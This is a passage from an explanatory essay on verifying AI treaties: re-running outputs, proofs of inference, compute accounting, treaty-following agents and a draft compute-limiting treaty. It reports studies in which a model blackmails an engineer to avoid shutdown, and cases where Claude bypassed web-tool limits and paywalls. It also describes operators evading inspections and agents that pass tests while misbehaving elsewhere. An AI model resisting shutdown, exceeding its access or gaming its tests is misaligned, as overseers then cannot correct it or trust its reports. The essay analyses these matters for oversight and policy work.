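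*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger version that combines simple verification devices inside ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both states have inspected and that can run calculations on secret data. As Lawfare explains, one state runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can be certain that the right program processed the right data but sees only the result. The program might only check whether a model's fingerprint is on the certified list and answer yes or no.

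Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate deliberately used pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries would use AI for secret work and that developers could spread training across many small sites. It is still a forecast about equipment that nobody had built and tested against attack at full scale. As a partial alternative, Scher and Thiergart suggest that states can often make up for technology that is not ready by letting inspectors in.

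### How many outputs to re-run

Suppose that a share f of a service's outputs came from another model, and that the inspector re-runs k outputs chosen at random. If every re-run of a substituted output exposes it, the chance that all k re-runs miss the substitution is (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share from another model | 300 re-runs | 3,000 re-runs | 30,000 re-runs |
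|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

As with road tests of driverless cars, an inspector needs about 3/f trials for a 95% chance of detecting a substitution that affects a fraction f of answers. This number does not depend on the size of the service, so 300 re-runs are as informative for a service that gives a billion answers a week as for one that gives a million. The inspector can also spread the re-runs over time. At 300 a day, there is a 95% chance of detecting a substitution of 0.01% of answers within 100 days, if it lasts that long.

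But a state may need an uncertified model for only a few important tasks. If that model produces m outputs in total, inspectors have to re-run roughly 3/m of all the data centre's outputs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. For 100 illicit outputs, that is 3% of everything the data centre produces, whatever its size. For ten, it is about 26%, and the inspectors would need a substantial data centre of their own. The working draft suggests that monitoring equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Random re-running within such a budget can detect routine use of an uncertified model, but will probably miss a model used for only a handful of answers.

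The formula also assumes a perfect test. If a re-run detects a substituted output only half the time, the inspector needs twice as many re-runs. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 1% of genuine outputs fail to match, 300 re-runs of an honest service will produce three mismatches on average, the same number a perfect test would find if the service used another model for 1% of its answers.

### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

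Mismatches can happen even when the operator is honest, because computers round numbers. A machine that keeps three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, since it rounds away each small addition, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on the type of chip and on how many other customers it is serving. The tiny differences that result can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a large open model the same prompt 1,000 times, on settings meant to remove randomness, and got 80 different answers.

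Karvonen and colleagues get around this by not regenerating the whole answer. They feed the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model and ask, at each token (a word or part of a word), which token the copy would have picked next. Models normally choose with some randomness, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. If the operator and the inspector share the seed, they also share the randomness. The test then measures how far apart the two choices are:

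δ = (ℓ[r] + T·g[r]) − (ℓ[p] + T·g[p])

Here r is the trusted copy's choice and p is the token in the record. The model's score for a token is ℓ, the random noise from the seed is g, and T is the temperature, which controls how much the noise counts. If the two choices agree, δ is zero. Suppose the copy prefers "river", with a total of 5.02, and the record has "stream", with a total of 5.01. The difference of 0.01 is probably due to rounding. If the record instead has a word with a total of 1.3, the difference is 3.72, and rounding is a poor explanation.

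The researchers tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups were honest but used different chips or software, while others had a deliberate fault, such as weights compressed to 4 bits per number, which makes a model cheaper to run but changes it slightly. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. The test separated the compressed model from the honest ones almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

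Checking an answer also takes less computing power than generating it. A model generates an answer one token at a time, but the trusted copy can process a finished answer all at once, often with three to five times the throughput. An inspector who checks 3% of a data centre's answers this way might therefore need computing power equal to only about 1% of the data centre's capacity.

The test performed worst on the largest of the three models when the researchers pooled honest runs from different kinds of chips. Honest runs then varied so much that the main version of the test could no longer detect the smallest faults. Its performance recovered when both sides used the same chips and software, and other ways of combining the scores also helped. A treaty would therefore benefit from specifying the equipment for re-runs in detail. Small changes are also hard to detect when they affect few answers.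 A slight alteration that becomes visible only after thousands of tokens may leave no clear sign in any single answer, and if it affects 1% of answers, the average over all answers shifts by only a hundredth as much as it would if every answer were affected.

Operators could reduce the noise by addressing its causes. Baker and colleagues list six causes of variation and a remedy for each. The remedies include recording the seeds, re-running requests in the same groups, and using whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition does not affect the result. They conclude that exact repetition is feasible when running a model, though it may require changes to how a service works.

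Karvonen and colleagues tested a second method, in which the operator saves a compressed record of the model's internal calculations for each token. It detected the 4-bit copy after two tokens. But the record shows only that the certified model processed the text. An operator could take text from any source, run it through the certified model afterwards and save a valid record. The test with the shared seed is better suited to a treaty because it checks how the text was generated.

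Some mismatches will remain, and the two states need to agree beforehand on how to handle them. A mismatch may come from a bug, a cosmic ray or a deliberate substitution. A state could not plausibly blame many mismatches on cosmic rays, because studies cited by Baker and colleagues put the memory errors they cause at no more than about 30 per billion hours of a device's operation, or fewer than three a year for 10,000 devices. A bug is a much more plausible explanation. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its service had gone unnoticed for weeks and had sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious machines more closely, and only later demand a pause or impose partial penalties.

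### Testing a service as a customer

An inspector who cannot enter the data centre can still buy answers from it and compare them with the certified model's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could generate reference answers themselves and test whether each company's answers appeared to come from the same distribution.

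The researchers measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token or character. Their measure for comparing the two sets adds the average similarity within the reference set to the average within the company's set, then subtracts twice the average between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. With averages of 0.30 and 0.34 within the sets and 0.25 between them, the result would be 0.14.

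In trials with known alterations, a test using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It also detected brief extra training on 1,000 examples more than half the time. This is encouraging for a treaty because further training can change a model's behaviour while leaving most of its abilities intact.

The researchers then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each, and 11 differed from Meta's weights. False alarms alone would have produced one or two. Some services were further from the original than a different model would have been. Compression to save money or a software error could have the same effect, so the companies may not have intended to deceive anyone. But customers had no way of knowing, and a regulator that relied on the model's name would have been wrong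 about a third of the time.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. One service's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave measurably different answers from the official models on sets of mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing such a test does not prove a service is using the model it claims, because the test covers only the sampled answers. Inspectors face a harder problem, since an operator who recognises an inspector's account could serve it the certified model and give everyone else another. Taps that record all the traffic do not have this weakness.

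### Proofs that replace the re-run

A cryptographic proof could remove the need for a sealed room. The operator's computer would produce a mathematical proof with each answer, showing that the answer follows from the committed weights and the given prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the inspector can check it without learning anything about the weights.

The obstacle has been computing time. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. A model takes one step per token, so proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. *TensorCommitments* (2026) still puts full proofs for large models at minutes of computing per query, and notes that TOPLOC, a method that needs less computing, requires the checker to have the weights and repeat the calculation.

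Several papers from 2026 describe ways to save time by proving only part of the work. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the operator first commits to the intermediate results at the boundaries between sections of the calculation, then proves a random selection of sections. With TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, the proof took 94.8 seconds for 8 tokens of text and 99.0 seconds for 16. Doubling the text added only about four seconds, so an operator could cover many requests with one proof and reduce the proving time for each. The researchers also completed one run with a 70-billion-parameter model. As with re-runs, though, checking only a sample can miss cheating. If the operator cheats in one of 80 equal sections and the inspector checks ten at random, the chance of detection is only one in eight.

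*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes checking randomly chosen paths through the network. At each point on a path, the checker compares the operator's claimed value with the value the genuine weights would give. A trace from a different model should fail quickly. To cheat, an operator would have to invent intermediate values that hold up along many paths at once. How hard this is depends partly on a hypothesis about how neural networks behave, so the check gives less certainty than a full proof.

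*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the operator publishes a hash of the model, saves about a kilobyte of data per token and faces random audits. The paper treats this overhead as negligible. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day would have to store about a petabyte daily, which would take many drives but still cost little compared with the chips.

These systems do not all prove the same thing. *Seal, Then Sample* uses a version of the model converted to simpler arithmetic, and a valid proof does not show that the converted model behaves like the original, so a regulator that had tested the original would have to test the converted one as well. The proof in *Sable* covers every bit of the calculation, but it currently suits models with public weights and requires the checker to see all the prompts and outputs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is more ambitious and aims to prove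 what a commercial service runs, including its hidden instructions, at full speed and without revealing the weights or the number of layers.

The commercial papers mostly assume that a company secretly serving a cheaper model wants to save money, so it gains nothing if faking the evidence costs as much as honest work. *FlashProve-Next* and *IMMACULATE* both use this reasoning. A state that wants to hide a military or intelligence project may be willing to pay for both the work it wants and the work needed to produce a clean record. An inspector facing such a state also needs to know whether the data centre had the spare capacity to do both.

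### Accounting for the remaining computing time

The usual method is compute accounting, in which an inspector compares the hours the chips were active with the hours the declared work needed and asks about any difference. Re-running the declared work confirms that it is genuine, and power meters show when the chips were busy.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. If the verified answers account for 95% of them, the missing 12,000 chip-hours are equivalent to 500 chips running around the clock. At the chip speed used earlier to illustrate the EU's threshold, 500 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, which exceeds the level at which Trager and colleagues' proposal would require a licence to train a model.

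Sensors outside the chips may be unable to measure computation to within 5%. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its theoretical capacity, depending on the task and the skill of the programmers, and that its electricity use does not directly show how many operations it performed. An inspector who assumes very efficient programming will accuse honest operators of hiding work, while one who assumes inefficient programming leaves room for a skilled operator to cheat. The inspectors could help operators become more efficient, which would narrow the range of plausible estimates and lower the operators' power bills, but it would also pass useful technical knowledge to a rival.

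Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler safeguard against secret training. Chips training a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips answering questions in text need very little communication with the outside. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The chips could then serve customers efficiently but not easily join a large training run. They could still run an uncertified model trained elsewhere, so inspectors would still need re-runs and accounting.

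### What a match leaves open

If all these checks succeed, the inspector knows that certain recorded answers came from the certified weights and that the declared machines had little time to run anything else. But the same weights, or different ones, may be running in a building the state never declared. Scher and Thiergart point out that properly monitoring a deployed model requires knowing about every copy in use, and they suggest strong security to keep the weights from leaving the monitored data centre.

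The certificate may also cover more than the weights. If it specifies the system's standing instructions, the inspector can look for them in the recorded prompts, or a proof of the kind *FlashProve-Next* aims for could include them. Tool use is harder to check, because the record may show that the model called a program to send a file, but not what the program then did on another computer. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, argues that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. An inspector would need such records from the tools as well as from the data centre.

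A broader audit could look at how an organisation uses its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI developers, from a time-limited review of particular systems to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. The auditors would have deep access to non-public information about a company's systems and practices. Companies might accept this from an auditor bound by their own country's law, but a defence ministry would be very unlikely to accept it from a foreign auditor.

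Even complete records may not reveal that an approved model is being used for a banned purpose, which the working draft describes as the hardest violation to detect. Software in the sealed room could screen the sampled prompts for signs of fraud or weapons work, but many requests look the same whatever the motive. A bank may ask a certified model to find weaknesses in its payment software so that it can repair them, and a foreign intelligence service may send the same code with the same question. Re-running the requests would produce a match in both cases, so an inspector could not use that check to tell them apart.

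## AI agents designed to obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that states use AI agents that carry out all orders except those that would breach a named treaty. The model itself would judge whether the treaty allows a request. If the treaty protected foreign banks, for example, an intelligence service's agent would refuse to look for weaknesses in one.

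A treaty-following agent obeys the government it acts for but refuses to violate the treaty. An AI-guiding treaty is the text the agent is built to follow, together with supporting institutions such as a tribunal. Proponents of this design consider today's agents too unreliable for it. They intend it for more capable agents, which they expect in the near to medium term.

### The problem of the loyal henchman

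The idea comes from work on domestic law, and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists Maas and Olasunkanmi's paper among the successors to that work. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposed agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break the law. The paper contrasted them with AI henchmen, the feared alternative, which break the law whenever this helps their principals. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse it, resign or call a newspaper, whereas an AI henchman would carry it out if that helped its principal. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even under contrary instructions, before giving them government power.

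AI henchmen would also make treaties harder to trust, as O'Keefe argued in an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 3*. An agent has no career to lose and no foreign bank account for another country to freeze, and it is less likely than a person to leak. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Even an honest government would be harder to trust, because its rivals could not tell whether it had ordered a hostile act or an agent had committed it unprompted.

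### Checking how an agent is built

Suppose two states agree not to attack each other's power grids through computer networks. To verify this by monitoring conduct, each state would need to see what the other's intelligence services ask their AI agents to do, which no service would allow. Arms control has often failed because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance also exposes military secrets.

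Most checking of treaty-following agents would happen before use. The two states could test an agent with forbidden orders until both were satisfied that it refused them. After that, they would mainly need to confirm that the agent in use was still the approved one, by comparing the fingerprint of its weights with the approved fingerprint. Nobody would have to read the agent's real orders. For these reasons, proponents expect the scheme to need fewer and less intrusive inspections.

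The fingerprint removes only part of the verification work, because it does not cover an agent's standing instructions. One suggestion is to publish these instructions, but each side must then verify that the other uses them. Another is for agents to connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgements with those of an independent agent. However, this would reveal to the server something about the agents' tasks, which the scheme is supposed to keep private.

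### From an order to a refusal

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a decision procedure for a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts. For example, a treaty might ban "cyberattacks on the other party's power grid", and a ministry might order its agent to hide dormant code in that grid for use in a crisis.

1. **Spot the issue.** The agent compares the order, and its own plan for carrying it out, with the treaty. It has to check the plan because even a lawful goal, such as estimating the neighbour's spare electricity, could lead it to break into the grid.
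2. **Read the provision.** The agent finds the ban and works through its possible meanings. Dormant code may or may not be an attack before anyone switches it on.
3. **Consult other sources.** Since the text is unclear, the agent looks at other relevant international law and at rulings by the treaty's tribunal. In this example, the tribunal has ruled that planting sabotage code is an attack.
4. **Estimate the risk.** The agent puts the probability of a breach at 95%. The treaty lets it act only if the probability is below 5%.
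5. **Refuse.** The agent declines and may suggest something lawful, such as strengthening the ministry's own grid.

Without the tribunal's ruling, the agent might have put the probability at 40%. It would still have refused under this treaty, but it would have planted the code if the limit had been 50%. The negotiators' choice of limit could therefore matter as much as their wording of the ban. The paper leaves the figure to the treaty or its tribunal.

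A full legal analysis before every action would use a lot of computing power. Under one proposal, agents could run this analysis only in doubtful cases, much as people call a lawyer only when they are unsure, or reuse the stored reasoning of other agents that faced similar questions.

The ministry could also divide the job among several agents, with one listing the grid's software, another writing the code and a third delivering it. According to the paper, each could consider its own part lawful while recognising that the combined result is not. Or the ministry could falsely tell the agent that the grid is a replica built for training. An agent usually knows more about its task than an inspector who sees one sampled prompt, but much of what it knows comes from its principal.

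### Which agents the treaty covers

The ministry may find it even simpler to use a different agent. Maas and Olasunkanmi ask whether a treaty should cover only a state's agents in certain fields, all the agents the state deploys, or every agent operating from its territory. They point out that a state could evade a narrow rule by passing the forbidden task to another government department. For example, if the treaty covered only the intelligence services, an agent at the transport ministry could plant the code.

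The paper nevertheless bases most of its analysis on the narrow version, because the wider ones raise further legal questions. It also suggests ways to extend the narrow version. States could promise to pass laws requiring private firms to use only agents that follow the treaty. The treaty could also make each state answer for any breach by an agent operating from its territory, which is stricter than general international law. A government would then gain less by giving the job to a contractor.

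Designing AI agents to obey a treaty works only if the other side can notice a breach and trace it. A country that is owed regular transfers of technology will soon notice if they stop. After a cyberattack, the victim may be unable to prove whose agent was responsible, or that an agent was involved at all. If a treaty forbids agents to automate AI research inside a government's own network, a breach could go unnoticed for much longer.

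The proposal addresses a gap in Trager and colleagues' plan for certifying states, which leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence work. Treaty-following agents are meant for such work too. But nothing in the software would stop a government from secretly running an ordinary agent alongside its approved ones. To rule this out, inspectors would have to account for the state's other computing, including any in data centres it has not declared. According to the proposal, states would struggle to hide such sites.

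### Who answers for an agent's breach

The main rules on state responsibility come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat them as authoritative. Under them, an act counts as a state's own if one of its organs commits it, even against instructions, or if someone else commits it on the state's orders or under its control. The state's intention generally does not matter.

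According to the drafters' commentary, an act of the state must involve "some action or omission by a human ...". A government whose AI agent broke the treaty without being told to could argue that no human had acted and that the state was therefore not responsible.

Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that the word "some" is an easy requirement to meet, since people deploy, configure and instruct the agent. The agent also depends completely on the government's computers, and the government can switch it off. They think this is enough to attribute the agent's acts to the state under a modest reading of the existing rules. The safest course would be to state this in the treaty.

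They advise against making agents legal persons under international law, because this would separate an agent from its government and weaken the government's promise. The domestic scheme of O'Keefe and colleagues is more ambitious on this point, because its agents would have legal duties without being legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical assessment of that scheme, compares this status with that of Spanish entities that lack legal personality. By contrast, a treaty-following agent would have no duties of its own. The treaty would bind the states, and the agent would be designed to comply with its text.

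The clause could also prevent the agent from exempting itself from the ban. A clever agent trying to please its principal might reason that treaties bind states, that it is neither a state nor a state organ, and that the ban therefore does not apply to it. This argument is much harder to make if the treaty names the models it covers.

Once the breach is attributed to the state, the injured state may take countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending its own obligations or imposing certain economic sanctions, but it still has to be willing to use them.

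### How an agent should read the treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains the usual rules for interpreting treaties. An interpreter reads the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements, the parties' practice in applying the treaty and other relevant international law, and may consult the negotiating records if the meaning is still unclear.

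Maas and Olasunkanmi expect an agent to have trouble with some of the evidence used to interpret a treaty. Negotiating records may be scattered or closed to the public, and a government could flood the internet with false evidence of how states apply the treaty. They cite the Pravda network, which in 2025 published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least 33% of the time.

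An agent's partiality toward its own government is harder to correct. Governments' lawyers often look for a defensible reading that suits their client, and governments will probably want their agents to do the same. Two states' agents could then interpret the same sentence differently and each act on its own reading. Proposed remedies include writing special definitions and rules of interpretation into the treaty, restricting agents to authenticated records, and appointing a tribunal of human judges. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so that agents had precedents from the start, but states might leave the treaty if the rulings moved too far from what they wanted.

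Research on how well models interpret treaties has had mixed results. *Judge AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Nelson which found that ChatGPT interpreted them competently. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that anonymous AI-written submissions received average to superior marks in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international contest in which students argue an imaginary case. The judges praised the submissions' organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. The models correctly described how to identify such a rule but then relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups.

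Work on national law and ordinary language points to similar weaknesses. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on either-or questions about the ordinary meaning of legal terms. Their answers changed with the wording of the question, and even GPT-4's matched human judgements only to a limited extent. In *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, Ringe (2026) asked four models to recognise methods of interpretation in decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Their average scores ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. They usually did worst on systematic interpretation, which means reading a provision in light of the surrounding law, as the Vienna rules also require.

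GPT-4 is an old model, and legal competence will probably improve as models become more generally capable. But an agent can fully understand a ban and still break it.

### Whether training on a text changes conduct

The best available evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines what kind of training reduced serious misconduct in three staged dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it can blackmail him to prevent this. The other two test whether the model will sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

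The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misconduct across the three dilemmas.

| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
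| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice in the last row worked even though it looked very different from the tests. Much of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

Another experiment was closer to training on a treaty. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though 19% is still far too high for a treaty. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it.

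Even a 1% failure rate could be too high. If a government ran 1,000 agents and each met one situation a month in which it could breach the treaty, there would be 12,000 such situations a year, and a 1% failure rate would lead to 120 breaches. The true failure rate could be higher or lower, because the experiments used dramatic fictional scenes and a treaty agent would mostly do routine government work.

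The results also suggest that an agent could pass certification tests and still misbehave elsewhere. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misconduct on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A government that knew which forbidden orders the examiners would give could likewise train its agent to refuse those and little else, so the examiners would need secret and varied tests.

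The success of the advice data is more encouraging, because it suggests that a model generalises better when it learns the reasons for a rule. Maas and Olasunkanmi recommend for legal reasons that a treaty state its purpose fully, which might also help with training. But Anthropic wanted its model to behave well everywhere, whereas a government may be content with an agent that passes the examination and then obeys the government.

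Further training could also weaken the effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement lasted through later training, but this training was itself aimed at preventing harm. A ministry would want to train its agents for logistics or intelligence work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a related project, did not test whether its improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks.

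In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's efforts to understand the inner workings of its models, was more cautious about the whole approach. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some methods generalize much better than others, but training that often fails to generalize is a poor basis for a treaty that has to work in situations its drafters did not foresee.

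Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around a limit in its web tool by using link-shortening services, or reached data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but an agent that treats ordinary restrictions as problems to solve may treat a treaty clause the same way.

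Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The decision procedure for treaty-following agents relies on written reasoning, which investigators would want to read after a breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that this reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. They suggest that states could settle for agents that, in repeated tests, reach conclusions the states find acceptable, but such tests are less reassuring if the agents can recognise them.

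Examiners could also study the model's internal activity, but a government would be very unlikely to give a rival the weights of the AI agents it uses for intelligence work. The examination would therefore have to take place somewhere like the sealed room described in the previous section.

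## A draft treaty that limits computing power, and the problem of hidden computing

An approved agent offers little assurance if its government can also run a different model in a building inspectors don't know about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how states might find such buildings. MIRI, a Californian non-profit, expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. The treaty would therefore stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing systems.

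The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states and be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would keep the registers and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. The draft's numbers are still useful because any agreement that forbids uncertified systems has to deal with hidden computing.

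### A permitted set without individual certificates

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft treaty therefore sets its limits in FLOP, as the EU AI Act does.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, then approval and monitoring |
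| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Running a model older than the agreement | Allowed, with monitoring of large groups of chips |

Before a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the developer must show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an agreed list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour. It can also test the finished model, mainly to learn whether the limits need to change.

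The draft treaty permits small models automatically, medium-sized ones once inspectors have approved their training, and old ones because of their age. Since permission rarely depends on how a model behaves in a test, evaluation awareness matters much less than it would under a system of certificates. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, so the treaty bans harmless large models and could allow a small model trained for a dangerous speciality without review.

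The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a third of the computing used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The weights of many are public, so the drafters saw no practical way to stop people from running these models and chose to limit further training of them.

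This exemption for old models depends heavily on when the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing research towards superintelligence. If a model could do that, they argue, states would have to control how people run it as well as how developers train new ones. Models have since improved a great deal, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that already do research. Negotiators today would have to decide whether to exempt such models, and might have to examine them one by one after all.

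### Registering the chips

The draft measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. Members would have to register any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s if the chips are in one place or are connected to each other at high speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

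Each member would have 120 days to find these clusters, put them in declared facilities and submit a register listing their locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until the technical body had certified its destruction, since a state could otherwise report working chips as scrap and keep them. Owners could keep their property, though those with small clusters might have to move the chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, power readings and re-runs of declared work, much like the checks described earlier for identifying which model a data centre is running. If the inspectors could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

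New chips should be easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count components at each stage of production and follow the finished chips to a registered site. China's growing chip industry would make this harder if China stayed outside the agreement.

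Watching only the best-known AI companies would not be enough. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

In principle, chips could also report where they are. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research explains that a chip can exchange signals with several servers, and that the delays show roughly where on Earth it is. But a well-equipped state could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the location.

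### What sixteen chips can train

If 16 H100s run at 40% of their maximum speed, the rate assumed in earlier examples, they perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15

operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, in about 18 days, and 10^24 FLOP, where the ban starts, in about five years. The drafters' own figures are 7.3 days and two years, because they assume less precise arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast, and 50% utilisation.

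On either assumption, the owner of a single unregistered cluster could break the reporting rule within weeks but would need years to reach the ban's threshold. If people learned to train a model efficiently across many distant clusters, they could reach it much sooner, so the draft also restricts research on that kind of training.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

If training becomes g times as efficient each year, then t years from now a run of L FLOP will produce a model about as capable as one that a run of L × g^t FLOP produces today.

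Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year (g ≈ 3). In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Such estimates depend on the choice of models, because some developers make up for inefficient methods by using more chips. But even at the lower rate, a fixed limit on computing power quickly becomes less effective.

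| Years after signing | What 10^24 FLOP is worth at threefold progress | At sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

The limit on unregistered chips would have the same problem. To keep the capability of unmonitored models constant, members would have to lower it from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or about a year and a half if they improve sixfold. After that they would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were feasible. Hardware is also getting cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with sixfold annual progress in algorithms, this would cut the price of hardware that can do the work of 16 H100s from $500,000 to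 about $8,000 in two years. These figures are probably too pessimistic for small clusters, since some improvements help large training runs more than small ones.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing to the recent growth in capability, although he called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

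On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous user backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

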